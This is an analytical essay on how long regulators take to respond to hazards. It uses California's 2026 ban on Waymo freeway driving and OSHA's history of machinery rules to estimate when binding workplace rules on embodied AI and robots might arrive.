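Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. In June, it recalled thousands of vehicles because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and entered such zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

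On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from all California freeways, citing the danger to road workers, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), a local news report, states that the ban covers both commercial rides and driverless testing.

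| Start of the clock | Date in 2026 | Time to the freeway ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cars enter construction zones | 18 May | 177 days |
| Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 | 5 November | 6 days |
| Car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles | 6 November | 5 days |

The six-day figure shows how fast the department could act once it had decided that the hazard was imminent. The 177-day figure better measures how long road workers waited for the ban, since the department itself called the May incidents similar. It does not measure how long they waited for a first response. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a department spokesman as saying that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". These earlier measures, including the recall, had not solved the problem.

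Meanwhile, in August the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, accepted the updated passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026)). The review concerned passengers, so it was not a finding that the cars were safe around road crews. But it shows that a company can get broader permission to operate while a known fault remains.

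Even 177 days is short by the standards of workplace regulation, and the department acted on construction-zone incidents that, according to Waymo, caused no injuries or collisions. By contrast, OSHA's emergency limit for vinyl chloride, the fastest case in its record, came two and a half months after the company reported deaths. But OSHA's limit applied to a whole industry, while California's order applies to one company and sets no general standard for how driverless cars must operate near road works.

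The order also applies only in California. Waymo voluntarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and on 20 November it announced two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over directions from people controlling traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and one still had no remedy at the end of the month, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Under California's rules, an open recall of the driving system is grounds for immediate suspension. The department could therefore take the affected cars off city streets too, without waiting for a collision.

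## Whether the workplace record predicts the pace for embodied AI

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways within days because the company needed a state permit to run them. A company needs no such permit to run a robot in an American warehouse. It is therefore tempting to predict that warehouse workers will wait as long for a robot rule as other workers waited for limits on silica or beryllium. The argument for that prediction goes like this:

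1. Binding limits have usually come years or decades after someone documented the hazard.
2. The delay came from the burden of proof on regulators, disputes over the evidence, and the lack of any duty to act.
3. The same causes apply to embodied AI.
4. Workers should therefore expect a similar wait for binding rules on embodied AI.

### A rule that the industry asked for

The claim that limits came late is well supported, at least for the United States. GAO's list covers every significant standard OSHA finished in thirty years, so the evidence extends beyond asbestos, beryllium and silica, which could mislead on their own because people study them partly because their limits were slow to arrive. Workers have also been waiting for a federal heat rule since 1972.

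The explanation for the delay is less certain. OSHA's rule on training forklift drivers is a good test of it, because the industry asked for the rule. In 1971 OSHA copied two sentences on training from a 1969 consensus standard. The private committee behind that standard had revised it four times by 1993, but OSHA's version stayed the same. On 15 March 1988 the Industrial Truck Association petitioned for a stronger rule and supplied draft wording and a model training programme. OSHA replied three weeks later that it would revise the rule after finishing other priority projects.

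It proposed new wording seven years later and issued the final rule in December 1998, as OSHA's *Powered Industrial Truck Operator Training* (1998) recounts. Along the way, 55 senators and 236 members of the House, a majority of each chamber, sponsored resolutions urging it to act. OSHA expected the rule to cost employers $16.9 million a year and to prevent 11 deaths and 9,422 injuries a year. If it would have saved lives at that rate from the start, the time spent on the rulemaking cost:

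11 deaths a year × 10.7 years ≈ 118 deaths

OSHA put the petition aside because it had no deadline and had other work. Strong opposition and disputed science cannot explain the decision. Officials told GAO that no document explained how the agency sets its priorities, and that its regulatory agenda fixes them for only six months at a time. Between 2000 and 2010, OSHA finished eight significant safety rules, on subjects ranging from steel erection to shipyard fires. The argument about embodied AI therefore has to include competition for a small agency's attention as a cause of delay, since a robot rule would face that competition even if every robot manufacturer supported it.

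### How far the same causes apply to robots

A permanent OSHA rule on robots would have to pass the significant-risk test, and Layne's count of 41 deaths in 26 years gives a sense of how hard that might be. At that rate, the number of deaths over a 45-year working life would be:

(41 ÷ 26) × 45 ≈ 71 deaths

The number of Americans who work near robots is probably well above 71,000, which would put their average risk of death below OSHA's benchmark of one in 1,000. OSHA could still make a case, because it can count injuries as well as deaths and could focus on maintenance workers. For forklifts, it relied on accident data and studies of training. But a new kind of humanoid would have almost no accident record, so OSHA would need test results or have to wait for people to get hurt.

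Disputes over evidence are likely for some robot hazards and unlikely for others. A blow from a robot arm is hard to dispute, but when a robot makes an error of judgement, the manufacturer can argue that a software update has already fixed the fault.

Whether regulators have a duty to act depends on the country. OSHA can leave robots off its agenda indefinitely, whereas EU law requires machinery to meet new AI requirements by August 2028. So the causes of past delays apply most fully to new kinds of robots in American workplaces.

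### How long OSHA took over machines

The dates in GAO's list show that three of OSHA's most relevant earlier rules on machinery were not issued quickly. Critics of the comparison with chemicals rightly point out that chemical limits require estimates of risk at low exposures, which a rule on machinery may not need, and that a crushed hand is visible at once, unlike a cancer. But the dates suggest that these differences do not make regulation much faster.

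| Rule | First public step | Proposed | Final | Rulemaking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that start power presses | July 1982 | March 1985 | March 1988 | 5.7 years |
| Forklift training | April 1988 | March 1995 | December 1998 | 10.7 years |
| Lockout of machinery | January 1977 | April 1988 | September 1989 | 12.7 years |

OSHA took more than eleven years to propose the lockout rule, then finished it in sixteen months. The rule seems to have worked well. GAO reports that OSHA credited it with a 55 per cent fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997.

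These three rules probably exaggerate how slow machine rules are, partly because GAO's list leaves out rules that OSHA began and finished in the 1970s. A broader selection also gives a lower figure. Adding the rules on powered platforms (6.4 years), platforms that hang from cranes (5.3), cranes and derricks (8.1) and structures that protect drivers when a vehicle rolls over (1.5) gives:

(5.7 + 10.7 + 12.7 + 6.4 + 5.3 + 8.1 + 1.5) ÷ 7 = 7.2 years

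Although someone else might choose a slightly different set of rules, 7.2 years is close to OSHA's average for all rules. Visible injuries make a hazard quicker to document, but they don't seem to make OSHA much quicker to write a rule about it.

### Where machinery law and permits already apply

Another objection is that robots, unlike many chemicals, already come under binding law. The objection is strong where a manufacturer must satisfy the law before selling or running a machine, as in Europe and on California's roads. Even in American workplaces, the lockout rule protects people who service robots. A worker waiting for a robot-specific rule is therefore better protected than someone who breathed silica before any limit existed.

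New requirements can still take a long time under these laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its requirements for AI in machinery are now due in August 2028. That is seven years and four months, almost as long as OSHA takes on average to issue a rule, although EU legislators did not have to prove a significant risk in court.

*Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026), a simulation study, gives the EU a much shorter lag of 1.67 years, measured from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the AI Act's entry into force in August 2024. But the Commission had proposed the law before ChatGPT existed, and most of the Act's duties did not yet apply when it entered into force. The figure is an input to a model, so it is poor evidence of how long regulation takes.

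In that model, passing the law a year earlier reduces the total burden on society by 64 per cent, while phasing it in over one year instead of two reduces it by 30 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that earlier passage moves the midpoint of the institutional response forward by a year, while the shorter phase-in moves it forward by only six months.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

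Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems come under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. Workplace regulation has examples of both. OSHA has not changed some of its exposure limits since 1971, and there is no federal rule on heat.

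The workplace record gives less support to the idea that regulators keep getting slower, since GAO's dates show no clear trend. For an unregulated hazard, the bigger problem may be that OSHA never starts writing a rule.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his book as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have invested in the technology, and workers and customers depend on it.

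Asbestos fits only half of this description. Controlling it did become costly, but insurers and doctors knew it was dangerous long before most countries regulated it, so knowing more about a hazard early on does not guarantee early action.

The dilemma also affects some risks more than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments have managed new technologies fairly well when they caused harm in familiar ways. A new engine may be poorly understood, for example, but chemists know what its exhaust gases do. The article finds regulation harder when the cause of harm is newly identified, the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology's uses are very broad and poorly defined.

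On this account, a blow from a robot should be one of the easier dangers to regulate. A 20 kg arm moving at a given speed hits a chest equally hard whether a fixed programme or a trained model controls it. Strain from working at a robot's pace is harder to regulate, because it depends on how employers organise the work. A general-purpose humanoid is harder still, since nobody can list all the jobs it will do.

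The article also explains why civil aviation became safe even though its worst accidents are rare and have complicated causes. A limited number of competent organisations operate standardised equipment, so lessons from one organisation's failure reach the others. Driverless car fleets have some of the same advantages, but thousands of warehouses that each combine different robots, software and contractors do not.

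### Liu's three kinds of governance lag

Liu applies the pacing problem to embodied AI and divides the delay into three parts. Observational lag is the time before the spread of robots and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time between a verified warning and a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time before help, such as retraining or wage insurance, reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

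The three can overlap, and one can be long while another is short. Suppose a warehouse uses robots to move goods while its staff still pick and pack them. Employment statistics might stay the same even if the staff's tasks, hours and pace of work all changed. Officials relying on those statistics could respond promptly to everything they saw and still miss most of the problem.

Liu is more concerned with jobs and market power than with injuries. Liu argues that slow government makes other harms worse, because they become entrenched before anyone detects or reduces them, but does not claim that it will always do more direct harm than job losses. To shorten the delay, Liu proposes that large users of robots report where they deploy them, that each company be responsible for the parts of the system it controls, that set thresholds trigger an official response, and that funds for affected workers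 pay out automatically.

In Liu's warehouse example of a trigger, officials would review an operator if its robots' running hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative.

The paper does not measure any of the three lags. Its deployment figures are for conventional industrial robots, and it acknowledges that there is little direct data on general-purpose ones. It therefore gives good reasons to worry about delay but cannot show how long the delay will be.

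The workplace record contains measured delays, but they are not quite the same as the institutional lag in Liu's scheme, which a formal regulatory review is enough to end. If putting silica on OSHA's agenda in 1997 counts as such a review, the institutional lag after NIOSH's 1974 warning was 23 years. Construction workers waited 43 years after that warning for a limit that inspectors enforced. Comparing a future "governance lag" for robots with the total lag for chemicals would therefore make robot regulation look faster than it was.

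### Why the same delay could do more harm

Software can spread much faster than a chemical. A factory that wanted to use benzene had to buy it and build equipment to handle it, whereas a manufacturer can change the behaviour of every connected robot with one update. If an update introduces a fault, thousands of workers could face a new hazard on the same day. A rule that takes seven years could also be out of date before it applies.

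Companies still have to build and install the robots. Perlo and colleagues point out that limited batteries, computing power and range of movement hold robots back, and Liu adds the cost of equipment, safety certification and fitting robots into each site. The danger may grow slowly while companies install robots, then change suddenly once many are in place.

Fast updates can also help workers, because a manufacturer may be able to correct a fault across a whole fleet within days, while nobody can remove silica dust from a worker's lungs. But a prompt repair may also weaken the case for a general rule, as happened when popcorn manufacturers reduced their use of diacetyl. Without that rule, other manufacturers would be free to make the same mistake.

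### The press rule that nobody could use

Acting early risks locking in the wrong design. OSHA's rule on power presses is the clearest example. These machines stamp metal parts by driving a ram down onto a die, and they can sever a hand. OSHA's 1971 rule required the operator to start each stroke with two hand buttons or a foot control. It let employers use a light curtain, which detects anything in the danger zone, as a guard. But it banned them from using the curtain to start the press, because OSHA had copied a consensus standard that contained the same ban.

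European factories had used sensor-started presses for decades, and one American company had a waiver to use them from 1976. OSHA came to believe they were faster and less tiring to use. They also protected people standing nearby, which hand buttons do not. In 1988 OSHA lifted its ban on them, on condition that an independent body it had approved checked each system at installation and every year afterwards. Industry and unions had both recommended such checks, and Sweden and Germany already had them.

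No American organisation completed an application to do the checking. OSHA (2004) found that after 15 years the company with the waiver was still the only one that could legally use the system. The agency had predicted that industry would save at least $100 million a year, net of costs. In 2004 it decided to align the whole press standard with a newer consensus standard, and in 2021 it published a notice about an update. In September 2025 OSHA was still renewing the paperwork approval for its 1988 sensor rule.

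GAO's figure of 5.7 years is therefore the time OSHA took to produce a rule that almost nobody could use. The case is good evidence against writing a particular design into law, especially when the agency may take decades to correct a mistake, but it is weaker evidence against regulating early. An early rule could instead limit how hard a robot may hit someone, which would leave engineers free to meet the limit with better sensors, softer materials or lower speeds.

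Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to keep decisions easy to reverse. Genus and Stirling list several of his methods, including keeping alternative technologies available and preferring systems that tolerate mistakes. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes legal versions of the same idea, such as rules that expire unless renewed, mandatory periodic reviews, and laws that state principles instead of detailed requirements. OSHA would struggle with the first two under present law. It lacks the staff to review its exposure limits, and if a rule expired before OSHA finished a replacement, workers would lose their protection.

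### What Perlo and colleagues would change

Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, certification before deployment, industry-led standards, clearer liability, and preparation for wider economic and social effects. Certification would shorten the wait most, because it would move the burden of proof to the manufacturer, as California's permits do for driverless cars. Requirements could vary with risk, so a toy would face lighter tests than a driverless limousine.

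The press rule shows that such a scheme could fail if nobody competent is willing to do the testing. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect existing consumer-safety laboratories to assess these robots, and suggest either a national testing laboratory or private assessors. If a government made certification compulsory before either was ready, it would in effect ban the robots or, more likely, postpone the requirement, as the EU did with its AI rules.

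They also want robots to carry "black boxes" that record sensor data from the minutes before an accident. That would help resolve the kind of disputes over evidence that delayed chemical limits, provided investigators could get the data. They say EU law is contradictory because the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety data for a year and the AI Act requires at least six months, but a company could comply with both by keeping the data for a year.

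The other proposals would probably do less to speed up binding rules. Perlo and colleagues hope that industry can write standards faster than international bodies, but the standards would still be voluntary. Clearer liability would encourage manufacturers to be careful, though a court can award damages only after someone is hurt. Safety research could supply evidence for a rule, but OSHA would still have to decide to write one. The paper doesn't estimate how long any of its proposals would take to adopt.

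### An estimate for a rulemaking that starts in January 2027

The next table shows when OSHA would finish a robot rule if it published its first notice in January 2027 and moved at the pace of earlier rules.

| Pace | Rulemaking time | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency route, as for vinyl chloride | Under 1 year | By the end of 2027 |
| Average with a deadline from Congress or a court | 55 months | Mid-2031 |
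| Power-press sensors | 5.7 years | Late 2032 |
| Average health rule | 6.3 years | Spring 2033 |
| Average of the seven machine rules | 7.2 years | Early 2034 |
| Forklift training | 10.7 years | Late 2037 |
| Lockout of machinery | 12.7 years | Late 2039 |

OSHA could legally issue an emergency standard for embodied AI, since its emergency power covers "new hazards" as well as harmful substances. Such a standard would suit a robot that had killed several people and was still in use, but the case for it would weaken if the manufacturer quickly withdrew or repaired the robot. According to GAO, OSHA's records showed 23 petitions for emergency standards by 2012, some about injuries from equipment, and the agency had generally refused them.

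The estimate for rules with deadlines also requires Congress to pass a law or a court to find that OSHA has delayed unreasonably. Without either, the average of the machine rules is the most reasonable single guide, and it points to about 2034.

Workers would wait longer than the table suggests. OSHA's own flow chart allows one to three years for preliminary work and a decision on whether to regulate. Employers then need time to comply. The forklift rule took effect three months after publication and gave them a year from publication to train their existing drivers. For a hazard that someone documents in January 2027, and that OSHA takes up promptly, the total lag would be between:

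1 year of preparation + 5.7 years of rulemaking + 1 year to comply = 7.7 years

3 years of preparation + 12.7 years of rulemaking + 1 year to comply = 16.7 years

That means a binding rule between late 2034 and late 2043. This range may be slightly too late, because OSHA can do some of its preparation after the first notice. It could also be far too early, because OSHA doesn't have to take up the hazard promptly. If it waited 23 years before starting a successful rulemaking, as it did with silica, it would not publish its first notice until 2050.

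These are estimates from a few old rules, and the newest machine rule among them dates from 2010. A new Congress could impose a deadline, or a notorious accident could quickly change OSHA's priorities. But the order that agencies identify ten rules for repeal for each new one makes OSHA less likely to start a rule at all. Whether OSHA starts one matters more than the exact pace, and the history of finished rules is little help in predicting whether it will.

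### How many robots could arrive first

The harm done by a wait also depends on how many robots companies install in the meantime. Liu reports that China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, which implies about 546,000 worldwide. If installations merely stayed at that rate from January 2027, companies would add:

546,000 a year × 4.6 years ≈ 2.5 million robots by mid-2031

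546,000 a year × 12.7 years ≈ 6.9 million robots by late 2039

Most of these would be conventional machines, and an OSHA rule would cover only those in the United States. General-purpose robots have no comparable baseline. Liu gives no forecast, and Perlo and colleagues expect deployment to accelerate but give no figure.

How many workers a slow rule leaves at risk depends partly on how fast the number of humanoids grows. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 were at work in January 2027 and the number doubled every two years, a rule made at the pace of rules with deadlines would arrive in mid-2031, when there would be about 49,000. A rule made at the pace of the lockout rule would arrive in late 2039, when there would be about 816,000, nearly seventeen times as many. If the number stayed at 10,000, the slower rule would still leave workers unprotected for eight more years, but far fewer of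 them would be at risk.
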